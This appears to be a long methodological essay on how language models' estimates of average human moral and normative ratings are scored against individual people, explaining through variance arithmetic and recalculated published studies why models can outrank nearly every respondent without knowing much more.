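The mock jurors' cases show how much reliability depends on the range of items. Average punishment ratings ran from 0.46 to 5.14, nearly the whole scale, and their variance was about 2.6. Among the five gravest of the ten stories, whose 14 versions averaged between 4.16 and 5.14, the variance between cases was only 0.06. If the personal variance *V* stayed the same, using only these stories would lower the single-rater reliability from 0.40 to about 0.02. People probably disagree less about grave cases, but even if *V* were only a third as large, the reliability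 would still be under 0.05. This drop comes from the narrower range of cases, not from worse judgment. Reliability will therefore be high for a set of items that runs from murder to rudeness, and low for a set made up only of contested cases or only of murders.

Raters also use more of the scale when they can compare cases. The mock jurors rated their first case before seeing any others, and these ratings tended to be nearer the middle. A study that shows each person a single case will therefore find smaller differences between cases than one that shows each person ten.

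The response scale limits *V*. Ratings from 0 to 6 can't have a variance above 9, which would take half the people at each end, but dollar awards have no such limit. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, had the same problem when it asked people for reasonable quantities, such as how many weeks late a building project may run. A few enormous answers inflated the averages and the spread on several questions, so the researchers removed extreme values from each question before comparing people with models. Trimming is a sensible way to get a usable average, but it also removes personal variance, so a *V* calculated afterward is too small.

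The spread also depends on who takes part. If a sample has two equal groups whose means on an item differ by *d* points, this adds *d*²/4 to the personal variance. Women's punishment ratings averaged 0.37 points higher than men's, which adds 0.03, or about 1% of the total. Two countries whose means differed by three points would add 2.25. Each sample in the table comes entirely or almost entirely from one country, so ratings from a worldwide sample would probably spread further.

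### When the spread is considered disagreement

Many people will object to treating all of this spread as error. One of the six dilemmas is the footbridge case, in which pushing a man to his death would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Someone who has thought hard about it and concluded that nobody may push him will give the same answer every week. It seems wrong to call that answer noise just because other people disagree. Patel and colleagues attribute the variety of human judgment to life histories, values and culture, and a person may have good reasons for values formed this way.

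In the test-retest results, about two thirds to three quarters of the spread repeats from one week to the next, so at most that much can be settled conviction. But some of the repeated spread doesn't come from considered judgment. A person who avoids the ends of every scale will avoid them again next week, and someone who misunderstands a sentence may misunderstand it the same way each time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also kept the dilemmas in the same order for each person in the first two rounds, so any effect of order would have repeated too. We can't tell from these studies how much of the rest of the repeated spread is reasoned disagreement.

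Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong see instability as a problem for anyone who relies on individual judgments. If a person says on Monday that the agent should act and a week later that he shouldn't, without learning anything in between, the two answers can't both be right. They argue that without a way to tell which is better, there is reason to doubt both. This is a fair point about the 14% of ratings that crossed the midpoint, but it doesn't apply to people who answer the same way every time.

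Each rating adds the square of its distance from the population mean to *V*, whether that distance comes from a conviction, a bad mood or a misclick.

In some settings, distance from the community's view is a mistake. Sunstein and colleagues describe a common view that jurors setting punitive damages are a sample of citizens who should estimate what the whole community thinks. On that view, a juror's sincere dissent makes the award less accurate, even if the dissenter has the better argument. They also consider it unfair when two companies that behaved equally badly pay very different sums. Galarnyk and colleagues likewise defend using the most common answer as their standard because they define a norm as what most people accept, but they concede that this overlooks real variation among the raters. These arguments don't apply to someone who is only saying what he thinks is right.

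The difference matters most on an item that divides people into two camps. Suppose half the population answers 2 on the dilemma scale and half answers 6. The population mean is 4, labelled "Neither", which nobody chose. The personal variance is 4.0, the same as if people had scattered evenly from 1 to 7, so the mean and variance together don't show that there are two camps. If a tenth of the population then moved from the first camp to the second, the mean would rise to 4.4, which still wouldn't match anyone's view.

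Every person in both camps has a squared error of 4 when scored against the original mean. A model that answers "Neither" has a squared error of zero, although both camps would say its answer was wrong.

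## From a small error to a high rank among individuals

A model's rank depends on how people's ratings are distributed as well as on the size of its error. On the dilemma that divides people between 2 and 6, a model that answered 3 or 5 would outrank the whole population, just as one that answered "Neither" would, because it would be one point from the mean of 4 and every person is two points from it. If the ratings had the same variance but scattered smoothly around 4, many people would be within a point of the mean and would outrank that model.

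### One item

To outrank a person on an item, a system has to be closer to the population mean than that person is. Suppose people's ratings follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ, and the system misses the mean by *d*. It beats everyone who is more than *d* above the mean or more than *d* below it. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its centre, then

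$$\text{share beaten} = 2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

With σ = 2 and *d* = 1, Φ(0.5) is 0.69, so the system beats 62% of people. It would beat 80% with an error of half a point, and half of people with an error of 1.35 points. These figures are approximate because real ratings are whole numbers on a bounded scale.

A system that misses by two points has a squared error of 4, the same as the average across people, but it beats only 32% of them. People far from the mean pull that average above most people's squared error.

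### Many items

Studies usually rank people on a whole set of items. On a single item, one person may be exactly right and another four points off. Over fifty items, everyone makes some small errors and some large ones, so people's mean squared errors end up close together. If everyone has σ = 2 and each person's distances from the means are independent across items, people's mean squared errors centre on 4 with a standard deviation of 4√(2/*n*) for *n* items, which is 0.8 for 50 items and 0.25 for 500.

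Suppose a system's root mean squared error (the square root of its MSE) is 1.8, only 10% less than a typical person's 2. Its MSE is then 3.24, or 0.76 below the centre. That gap is about one standard deviation with 50 items and three with 500. The table shows the share of people that this system and some others beat. The figures are calculated under the assumptions just stated, using the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared normal values.

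| System's root mean squared error | 1 item | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.8 | 37% | 62% | 83% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 2.0 | 32% | 44% | 47% | 48% | 49% |
| 2.2 | 27% | 28% | 15% | 8% | 0.1% |

With enough items, a system that moves from slightly farther from the population mean than the typical person to slightly closer goes from losing to nearly everyone to beating nearly everyone. We can therefore infer very little about the size of a system's error from a rank above 99.9% of people. On 500 items, that error could be 1.8 points or 0.1 points.

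Economic forecasts show the beginning of this effect. McNees (1992), in *The uses and abuses of ‘consensus’ forecasts*, found that roughly a third of forecasters were more accurate than the consensus on any one variable. But each forecaster did relatively poorly on at least one variable, so beating the consensus on all of them was much harder than beating it on one.

### When some people are consistently closer

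The table is calculated on the assumption that nobody is reliably closer to the mean than anybody else. Suppose instead that half the population has a personal variance of 2 and the other half has 6, so the average is still 4. The system with an MSE of 3.24 then beats about 50% of people on either 50 or 500 items, because it beats nearly everyone in the second group and almost nobody in the first. Adding items moves those shares closer to 100% and 0%.

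Level differences have a similar effect because they repeat on every item. If level accounts for 1 of the 4 points of personal variance, then over a very long test each person's MSE approaches 3 plus the square of that person's own level difference. People whose general level is close to average end up with an MSE between 3.0 and 3.24, which is lower than the system's. The system therefore beats only about 62% of people, however many items there are. To beat everyone, it would need a root mean squared error below 1.73.

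People differ in both ways, so a system that is only 10% closer than the typical person will usually rank lower than it does in the table. But 1.73 is a large error on a ten-point scale. A system can outrank everyone while being off by more than a point on a typical item, unless some people's judgments are very close to the averages.

### Is the advantage automatic?

A system that gives exactly the population mean has no error, so nobody can beat it. But a system with less error than the average person doesn't necessarily beat most people.

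Suppose nine people answer 0 and one answers 10, so the mean is 1. Each of the nine has a squared error of 1 and the tenth has 81, so the average is 9. A system that answers 3 has a squared error of 4, less than half the average, yet nine of the ten people are closer to the mean. The same can happen with absolute error. The average is then 1.8, so a system that is off by 1.5 does better than average but is still farther from the mean than those nine people.

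Some minimum is guaranteed when the scale has ends. Suppose nobody can be more than *M* points from the mean, and the system beats a share *p* of people. Those it beats have squared errors of at most *M*², and everyone else's are at most *d*². The average *V* therefore can't exceed *pM*² + (1 − *p*)*d*², which rearranges to

$$p \geq \frac{V - d^2}{M^2 - d^2}$$

For an item in the middle of a scale from 0 to 9, *M* is 4.5. With *V* = 4 and *d* = 1, the system is sure to beat at least 16% of people. It would beat 62% under the normal curve and everyone under the two-camp distribution.

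Economists have met the same confusion. Manski's *When consensus choice dominates individualism* (2010) explains that, by Jensen's inequality, the average of a group's forecasts does at least as well as those forecasts do on average. But it is the median forecast, not the average, that is sure to be at least as close to the right answer as half of the group's forecasts. If the right answer is above the median, every forecast at or below the median is at least as far away, and these make up at least half of the group. The same argument applies if the right answer is below the median.

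Suppose an outside standard puts the right answer at 0. The nine-and-one group then shows the difference. Its mean of 1 has a squared error of 1, while the members' squared errors average 10, but nine of the ten members are closer to the right answer than the mean is. The median is exactly right. Manski credits McNees with pointing out both rules, and quotes his complaint that forecasting research overlooked "simple, well-known, yet often ignored arithmetic principles."

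McNees also compared the consensus calculated from a set of forecasts with the previous consensus, which forecasters could have looked up before making their own forecasts. The previous consensus was much less accurate. A language model has to estimate the average without having everyone's answers to compute it from.

### Two baselines that need very little knowledge

A system can sometimes beat the average individual by giving the same answer to every item. If that answer is the grand mean, the average rating over all items, its error on each item is the distance between that item's mean and the grand mean. Its MSE is therefore *B*, the variance between items. The average individual's MSE is *V*, so the constant answer has the lower MSE whenever *B* is smaller than *V*, or equivalently, whenever single-rater reliability is below one half.

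The three invented acts have averages of 2, 5 and 7, so always answering with their grand mean, 4.67, gives an MSE of 4.22. That is worse than the average individual's 2.93 and beats only Dov's. These acts have a reliability of 0.59. Mock jurors' outrage ratings have a lower reliability, no more than 0.39, so a constant answer at their grand mean would beat the average juror. It would also beat the average individual on rules of thumb, for which Galarnyk and colleagues found near-zero reliability.

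With many items, this baseline can outrank almost everyone. If *V* is 4 and *B* is 3.24, the reliability is 0.45 and the constant answer's root mean squared error is 1.8. If people all have the same spread, it beats 99.9% of them on 500 items, even though it rates murder and jaywalking the same. The constant doesn't have to equal the grand mean exactly. A constant that is off by *c* points has an MSE of *B* + *c*², so in this case it could be off by 0.87 before its error matched the average individual's. Correlation reveals the problem because a constant answer cannot rise and fall with the averages.

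The second baseline uses one person's knowledge of the items, but more cautiously. Take a person's rating *x* and move it part of the way toward the grand mean *g*, so that the new answer is *g* + *w*(*x* − *g*), with *w* between 0 and 1. Its distance from the item's population mean *m* is

$$w(x - m) - (1 - w)(m - g)$$

When we square this and average over people and items, the cross term vanishes, as it did in the error equation. That leaves *w*²*V* + (1 − *w*)²*B*. The first part is personal variance, which shrinks as the rating moves toward the grand mean. The second is the price of making all the items look more alike than they are. The total is smallest when *w* = *B*/(*B* + *V*), which is the single-rater reliability, and the error is then

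$$\frac{VB}{V + B}$$

With *V* = 4 and *B* = 5, *w* is 5/9 and the MSE falls from 4 to 2.2. If everyone had the same spread, a system with that error would beat more than 99% of people on 50 items.

For the five invented raters, the best *w* is 0.59. Ben's ratings of 3, 8 and 6 become 3.68, 6.63 and 5.45, and his MSE drops from 3.67 to 2.63. MSE falls for all five raters, and the average goes from 2.93 to 1.73. A person whose ratings were exactly 2, 5 and 7 would do worse, since moving them toward 4.67 would introduce errors.

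The adjustment makes Ben's ratings better predictions of the average by making them less extreme, without adding any information about haircuts or wallets. Ben had no reason to adjust his ratings if he was asked only for his own opinion, but a system told to estimate the average does. Such a system could therefore know no more than one ordinary person about which acts people condemn and still outrank nearly everyone who gave their own opinion. The adjustment needs only two further numbers, the grand mean and the reliability, and researchers can estimate both from the ratings they collect.

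Moving all of a person's ratings toward one number by the same proportion doesn't change their correlation with the average ratings. If a model has a lower MSE than most people but its correlation is no higher than a typical person's, its advantage probably comes from giving less extreme ratings. A higher correlation is better evidence than a low MSE that the model distinguishes between the items more accurately.

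### When the answer key is a majority vote

Some studies use labels instead of ratings, such as whether a comment is about fairness. The majority answer then replaces the mean. Suppose the majorities on four items are 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the population. A randomly chosen person agrees with the majority 75% of the time on average. A system that always gives the majority answer scores 100%, and its 25-point lead equals the average size of the minority.

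As with ratings, more items make the ranking more extreme. If people's answers are independent from item to item, 30% of them will side with the majority on all four items and tie with the system. With ten items of each kind, only about six people in a million will match the system on all forty. A typical person matches 30 of the 40 majority answers, and even a system that matches only 34 beats about 90% of people.

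Dropping contested items reduces the system's advantage. Without the items that split 70–30 and 60–40, individuals average 85%, and the system's lead falls to 15 points. Before testing models on Reddit comments in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) excluded comments that some annotators had called non-moral and others had assigned to a moral category. This removed some of the most disputed cases and left 5,594 comments. They counted a label as correct if it passed a 50% threshold among the comment's annotators.

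GPT-4 did best of the models tested, but it often differed from the majority. Averaged over five categories of moral concern, it gave 70% of the labels that the majority gave, and only 48% of its own labels matched the majority's.

Each of these comments had between two and six annotators, and on panels that small a member can even score higher than a system that always gives the population's majority answer. If 70% of the population would say yes to an item, and three people chosen at random supply the official label, each of the three agrees with the panel's majority 79% of the time, because their own vote helps decide it. The system agrees 78% of the time, because the panel's majority sometimes differs from the population's. A fourth person chosen at random, whose vote doesn't count towards the label, agrees only 61% of the time.

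Researchers can remove the panel members' advantage by scoring each person against everyone else's votes. Skorski and Landowska report that Bulla and colleagues ranked annotators this way, but consider the ranks statistically fragile and use a different method.

### The comparison with moral annotators

Skorski and Landowska used tweets, Reddit comments and passages from news articles. Annotators and models labelled these texts for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models, all released in 2024 or 2025, received a short instruction to act as an expert in moral psychology and answer true or false for each concern.

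The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two percentages: how often an annotator marks a concern in texts that contain it, and how often they leave it unmarked in texts that don't. This was a good choice because answering "no" for every text would give high ordinary accuracy for a rare concern, but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The annotations per text are calculated from the published totals. Each range gives the lowest and highest values across the models and concerns.

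| | Tweets | News passages | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 33,686 | 54,867 | 17,885 |
| Human annotators | 23, trained | 654, crowd-sourced | 6, trained |
| Annotations per text | 3.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Average human balanced accuracy, five concerns | 67–75% | 62–64% | 69–76% |
| Models' balanced accuracy, five concerns | 76–90% | 72–89% | 72–91% |
| Models' percentile, five concerns | 63–100 | 75–98 | 43–100 |
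| Models' percentile, any moral content | 42–54 | 95–100 | 14–57 |

The claim that models typically rank in the top 25% fits the single concerns, where 38 of the 45 percentiles are 75 or higher. On the simpler question of whether a text has any moral content, the models were near the middle on tweets. On Reddit, two of the three were at the 14th percentile, which is last place among six coders and one model. They did far better on news, but Skorski and Landowska warn that the news results for this question are unreliable because the annotators supplied only positive labels.

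### How the true labels are inferred

Skorski and Landowska estimated the labels with a variant of the Dawid-Skene model, a standard method for combining the votes of unreliable annotators. It assumes that each text has one true label for each concern and that each annotator has two error rates, one for missing a concern that is present and one for seeing one that is absent. Nobody knows the labels or the rates in advance, so the method searches for the combination that best explains all the votes, starting from a weak assumption that people are right more often than wrong.

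This improves on counting votes because it can give more weight to a mark from an annotator who rarely marks anything. It also corrects for something like a level difference, since a person's general readiness to say yes shows up in their two error rates. But it treats every remaining disagreement as random error. If one coder has a settled view that jokes about religion violate sanctity, and the others don't share it, the method counts her as unreliable.

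Individuals fall short of these labels for much the same reason they fall short of a majority. A further difficulty is that the researchers fitted each language model as one more annotator, so its answers helped determine the labels they scored it against.

We can use the published error rates to estimate how much one vote matters. On average, people missed 52.7% of the concerns that were present and marked 10.1% of those that were absent. A human "yes" is therefore 47.3/10.1, or 4.7, times as likely when the concern is present as when it is absent. For a human "no", the ratio is 52.7/89.9, or 0.59. Suppose a fifth of texts contain the concern, which makes the starting odds 0.25, and only one of three annotators marks it in a given text. The odds become 0.25 × 4.7 × 0.59 × 0.59 = 0.40, or a probability of 29%, so the concern is probably absent.

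The language models missed 19.4% and had a false alarm rate of 16.1%, so a model's "yes" multiplies the odds by 5.0. If the model marks the same text, the probability rises to 67% and the estimated label changes to "present". If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 9%. Either way, the final label agrees with the model. (This calculation applies average error rates to everyone, whereas the actual method estimates them separately.)

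Human annotators also help determine the answer key they are scored against, but each labelled only some of the texts, while a model labels virtually all of them. On the news passages, with 1.3 human annotations per text, a model supplied about 43% of the votes. Even so, having a vote in the key doesn't guarantee a high rank. GPT-5 mini, tested only on the news passages, ranked between the 45th and 49th percentiles on three of the five concerns. A cleaner test would estimate the labels from human votes alone and exclude each person's own votes when scoring that person.

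### Missed concerns and false alarms

The models' advantage comes entirely from missing fewer concerns, since their false alarm rate was higher than people's. Whether this makes them more accurate depends on how common the concern is. If it appears in 100 out of 1,000 texts, the average person misses 53 and wrongly marks 91 others, for 144 mistakes. The average model misses 19 and wrongly marks 145 others, for 164 mistakes. The model still scores higher on balanced accuracy because that measure gives the 100 texts as much weight as the other 900. By the published rates, people make fewer mistakes in total when a concern appears in fewer than about 15% of texts.

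A moderator who would rather check ten harmless posts than overlook one threat may well prefer the model. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, an article about the study for general readers, makes this case by comparing the model to a vigilant security guard. But the article overstates the result when it describes the average annotator as missing moral content in more than half of the texts that actually have it, because the labels are estimates that depend on the model's own votes and on how the researchers chose to resolve disagreement.

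The same model can have a very different miss rate under a different rule for resolving disagreement among annotators. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) used tweets and Reddit comments from the same two collections as the comparison with annotators, but counted a concern as present if any annotator had marked it. Under this rule, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 70% of the Reddit comments that expressed sanctity and 54% of those that expressed loyalty. Against the statistically estimated labels, it missed 8% and 9%.

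The earlier paper therefore concluded that language models systematically under-detect moral content, while the later one concluded that they are more sensitive to it than people are. These conclusions don't strictly contradict each other, because the first study compared the models with specially trained classifiers and the second compared them with individual annotators. But the "any annotator" rule would also have changed the human scores. No person could have had a false alarm, because a text counted as moral if even one person marked it.

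## Why a language model's answers carry little personal variance

A program could imitate people perfectly by picking one member of the population at random for each survey and answering every item exactly as that person would. Its expected squared error against the population means would be *V*, the same as the average individual's, because it would copy that person's level, pattern and occasion differences. Its rank would depend on who was picked, so it would be as likely to finish in the bottom tenth as in the top tenth, and over many surveys it would beat half the population on average.

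If the program picked a new person for every item, it would have the same expected error but could rank lower. On a very long test, its MSE would settle at *V*, while most people's would settle below *V*, because a minority with unusual general levels raise the average. If level differences make up 1 of the 4 points of personal variance, the program would beat only about 32% of real people.

Both versions accurately reflect how people answer, but they would look mediocre next to a system that estimated each average decently. Such a system therefore ranks high partly because it leaves out human variation.

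### One model, many runs

Suppose we put the same question to a language model many times. Write *b* for the gap between its long-run average answer and the population mean, and *R* for the variance of its answers from run to run. By the same algebra as for people,

$$\text{expected squared error of the average of } k \text{ independent runs} = b^2 + \frac{R}{k}$$

A person's error splits the same way if we treat days as runs. In the dilemma ratings that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected, *V* was about 3.8, of which about 1.3 was occasion variance. Averaging each person's ratings over many weeks would lower the expected squared error only to about 2.5, because differences in level and pattern persist from week to week. If a researcher compares the average of 20 model runs with people's single answers, the averaging removes 95% of *R* from the model's error while leaving all the occasion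 variance in the people's.

How much averaging helps depends on what varies between runs. If each run imitated a different random person, *b* would be zero and *R* would equal *V*. With *V* at 4, averaging 20 runs would cut the squared error to 0.2, and a model that was mediocre with one answer per item would outrank nearly everyone without any change to the model itself. If the runs are nearly identical, *R* is close to zero, so averaging hardly matters and the model's rank depends on *b*.

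The prompt can also change *b*, depending on whether it asks for the model's own opinion or for an estimate of other people's. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 short statements and, separately, whether most people would. In their published scores, 23 of the 35 models matched the human majority more often when asked about most people. GPT-5 rose from 71.9% to 79.6%, but GPT-3.5 fell from 78.3% to 75.4%.

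### Sampling temperature

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a score *z* for every possible next token, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how the scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature *T* makes the most likely token even more likely, and as *T* approaches zero the model picks it every time. At very high temperatures, all tokens become almost equally likely.

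On an invented item scored from 0 to 9, half the population answers 1, 30% answer 4 and 20% answer 8, so the population mean is 3.3 and the personal variance is 7.21. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model gives these three answers with those probabilities.

| Temperature | Chance of answering 1, 4 and 8 | Average of many runs | Squared error, one run | Squared error, average of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
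| 1 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 3.30 | 7.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 65.8%, 23.7%, 10.5% | 2.45 | 5.92 | 0.99 |
| Near 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 5.29 | 5.29 |

A low temperature slightly improves the model's score with a single run but makes it much worse with 20. This is because a low temperature moves the model's average away from the population mean and toward the most common answer, and more runs don't correct that shift.

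### The mean, the most common answer and the extreme

A model whose runs all agree may be giving the mean, the most common answer or one end of the scale. The most common answer is close to the mean when ratings bunch evenly around one value, but it can be far from the mean when ratings are lopsided, as in the table, or divided. If 51% of people answer 6 on a dilemma and 49% answer 2, the most common answer is 6 and the mean is 4.04. A model that answered 6 would be about as far from the mean as each of those people.

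An extreme answer is close to the mean only if nearly everyone answers near that end of the scale. Americans rated kissing at the movies 4.57 on average, so an answer of 0 or 9 would miss the mean by more than four points.

One real case falls between these. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran GPT-3.5 on 14 psychology studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated them with thousands of people. In one study, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much blame a company chairman deserved for a harmful side effect of his decision. All 520 runs of GPT-3.5 gave the maximum, as did 49% of the 4,000 people.

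The percentages that Park and colleagues report give a human mean of about 6.0 and a personal variance of about 1.5. The model's squared error was therefore about 0.9, lower than the average individual's. But the model was farther from the mean than the 24% of people who answered 6 and just as far from it as the 49% who answered 7, so it was closer than only about a quarter of people.

### How narrow the answers are

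Park and colleagues ran each of 14 studies about 1,000 times on a language model at the default temperature of 1.0, expecting the answers to vary. In six of the studies, at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a central question, which made the planned analysis impossible. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded to questions of opinion as if they had one right answer. The model judged the push in the footbridge dilemma wrong in all 1,030 runs, while 83% of the people in Many Labs 2 judged it wrong. When told to answer as a person with a random combination of characteristics such as age, race, religion and education, the model still judged the push wrong in all 982 usable runs.

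The answers weren't uniform on every question. When the question was whether the trolley may be diverted so that it kills one person instead of five, the answer was yes in 36% of runs.

Some of the uniform answers depended on the order of the options. On the question of how much praise the chairman deserved for a helpful side effect, 99% of runs chose "a lot of praise" when that option came last, and 96% chose "no praise" when that came last. The average on the seven-point scale was about 7.0 in the first order and 1.2 in the second. Anyone who had tried only one order would have had 520 nearly identical answers, a tiny standard error, and no sign that the order mattered. Averaging the two orders gives about 4.1, a moderate answer that hardly any run gave. Of the nine uniform answers that the researchers rechecked, three changed with the order, and the other six, including the one about blame,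 mostly held.

That was a single model, tested in early 2023. Patel and colleagues, at Duke University, tested 26 models released in 2024 and 2025 on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They ran each model 20 times at a temperature of 1. They also surveyed 500 people, but compared only roughly 250 of them with the models, because they asked the rest for the ideal amount. They conclude that the models' answers are close to the average human answer and vary much less than people's. On the landlord question, almost every run of every model gave 24 hours.

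The second conclusion is right for most questions but not all. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25, but this count includes questions on which the models varied more. The researchers also report the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the middle answer, for 22 questions. The models were more uniform than people on 13 of these, equally uniform on four and less uniform on five. These figures pool all 26 models, so some of the spread comes from differences between models, and each model's own runs could vary less than the pooled answers do.

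The models' answers were uniform but not always close to the human median. Asked what share of its profits a car manufacturer should spend on extra safety features, people gave a median of 15%, and half of them were within five points of it. The models' median was 5%, with a typical deviation of only two points. A model that answered 5% would be farther from the human median than at least half the respondents. Asked how many days the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, people gave a median of 10 and models a median of 90. This gap is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the models were not "wildly divergent" from people on any question.

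Patel and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that models repeat themselves on open-ended prompts and that different models' answers resemble one another even more.

### How training may narrow the answers

After training a model on a large body of text, developers usually train it further by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. If the training only maximised the average reward, the model would give the first answer every time. Real training methods usually keep the model from going that far, but they still push it toward the answer most raters prefer.

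Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this kind of training explains why most models' probabilities of agreeing with a statement were near 0 or 1, while people were often close to evenly divided. This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because all 35 models had already been trained to follow instructions, and there were no earlier versions to compare them with.

### Commonsense judgments, where most models fell below the median person

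The commonsense study's main result shows that a lack of variation doesn't guarantee a high rank. Nguyen and colleagues used ratings from 2,046 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person judged 50 statements, which ranged from "A ball is round" to aphorisms and claims from campaign emails. On average, 23 people judged each statement. They answered yes or no to the same two questions as the models.

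The consensus score is the percentage of statements on which a respondent's own view matches the majority's. The awareness score is the percentage on which their prediction of the majority view is correct. The overall score is the square root of their product, so a respondent needs high scores on both to do well overall.

| | Consensus | Awareness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
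| Flan-T5-XXL | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% |
| Median person | – | – | 79.4% |

Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of people, and Claude 3 Opus beat about a third. All the models except GPT-5 date from mid-2024 or earlier, and GPT-5 may have been at a disadvantage because its prompt discouraged it from reasoning before answering.

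The researchers removed run-to-run variance by taking each model's more likely answer. Where they couldn't read the probabilities directly, they asked the same question between 23 and 50 times and used the more frequent reply. This left only *b*, the model's consistent disagreement with the majority.

Yes/no questions also increase the error from that disagreement. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the population mean is the share of people who agree. If 80% of people are on one side, the average individual's squared error is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. A model that always takes the majority side has an error of 0.04, and one that always takes the minority side has an error of 0.64. Over many such statements, a model that takes the minority side 20% of the time, as often as people do, does no better than the average individual, even if it gives the same answer to each statement on every run. On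 a rating scale, a model can limit its error on a doubtful item by answering near the middle, but on a yes/no question it has to pick a side.

People had a small advantage in this study because their own votes helped decide the majority. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by adding each model's vote to the count, which raised every model's score by between 1.1 and 1.7 points and barely changed their order. Measured against the original human median, 24 models would still fall short instead of 25. (This is a rough comparison, since an extra vote would change people's scores slightly too.)

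Respondents score points for agreeing with the majority, even when the majority is careless. The models may have lost some points by reading statements too literally. In one reply, GPT-4o rejected "People open a window when they feel hot" because some people use fans or air conditioning instead. That is true, but a respondent who reasons this way loses a point whenever most people agree with the statement.

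## Two studies of everyday norms, recalculated

Four models from 2025 came closer to the average American rating than almost any individual American did. The ratings were on a scale from 0 to 9, where a model can answer near the middle when it has little information.

Strimling and colleagues tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that August. They asked each model to estimate the average American rating for each of the 555 scenarios in the 2023 survey, and averaged five answers per scenario. The models could use up to two decimals, while the survey respondents had answered in whole numbers.

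The table gives each model's MAE and the number of respondents who were farther from the averages than the model was. The right-hand columns repeat the comparison after rounding the models' estimates to whole numbers. The respondent counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| | MAE | Respondents beaten, of 555 | MAE after rounding | Respondents beaten after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
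| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 555 (100%) | 0.75 | 553 (99.6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 552 (99.5%) | 0.85 | 548 (98.7%) |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 550 (99.1%) | 0.88 | 543 (97.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 544 (98.0%) | 0.95 | 533 (96.0%) |

In their abstract, the researchers report 100% for GPT-4.5 and 96.0% to 98.7% for the other three models. GPT-4.5's figure is for unrounded estimates and the others are for rounded ones, which makes its lead look bigger than it was.

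A respondent could also look accurate because they happened to get fifty easy scenarios. Strimling and colleagues therefore compared each respondent with each model on that respondent's fifty scenarios, and the results hardly changed.

### How far people were from the averages

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well a typical respondent did. The median standard error was 0.32, with about forty ratings per scenario, so ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2.0 points. On a bell curve, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations. A typical respondent's MAE was therefore around 1.6, more than twice GPT-4.5's. (If each scenario had fifty ratings, as simple division suggests, the two figures would be 2.3 and 1.8.)

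If everyone's ratings scattered this widely, and independently from one scenario to the next, people's MAEs over fifty scenarios would centre on 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.17. The best of 555 people would score about 1.1, so any model with a lower MAE would beat all of them.

The real respondents were more varied than that. In the table, two of them scored 0.75 or lower, twelve scored 0.88 or lower, and 22 scored 0.95 or lower. If scatter were equal and independent, we would expect nobody below 0.95. A bell curve centred on 1.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.35, twice the predicted figure, fits these counts reasonably well.

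Some people may be consistently closer to the averages than others, but the design of the survey could also have produced much of this variation. Each person rated ten behaviours in five situations, so one unusual opinion about flirting affected five ratings. If a person's ratings of a behaviour differed from the average by the same amount in all five situations, fifty ratings would give no more information about that person's accuracy than ten independent ones, and the standard deviation would be 0.39.

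GPT-4.5's first place was therefore harder to achieve than the simple calculation suggests, because the best respondent had an MAE between 0.68 and 0.75, not 1.1. A high rank still didn't require an error that low. On the fitted curve, an MAE of 1.15 is enough to beat 90% of respondents, and cutting it by two fifths, to 0.68, raises the rank by only ten percentage points.

In *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the result even more striking because "the game is rigged in favor of humans", whose typical answers define the right ones. But the scoring favors people's average answer, not any individual's. A respondent gains almost nothing from having contributed to the average, and she loses points wherever her answers differ from it.

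### What simple formulas would score

A model's low MAE could come partly from bland answers. A constant-answer baseline, which gives every scenario the same rating, helps gauge how much. Its error depends on *B*, the variance of the scenarios' averages, and the published results set a rough upper limit on *B*.

GPT-4.5's estimates had a squared correlation of 0.89 with the averages, so even the best linear rescaling of them would leave a mean squared error of 11% of *B*. The error without rescaling can't be smaller, so the model's MSE is at least 11% of *B*. The MSE was probably about 0.8, judging from the model's MAE and its ten largest misses. *B* is therefore at most about 7.3, and the standard deviation of the averages is at most about 2.7.

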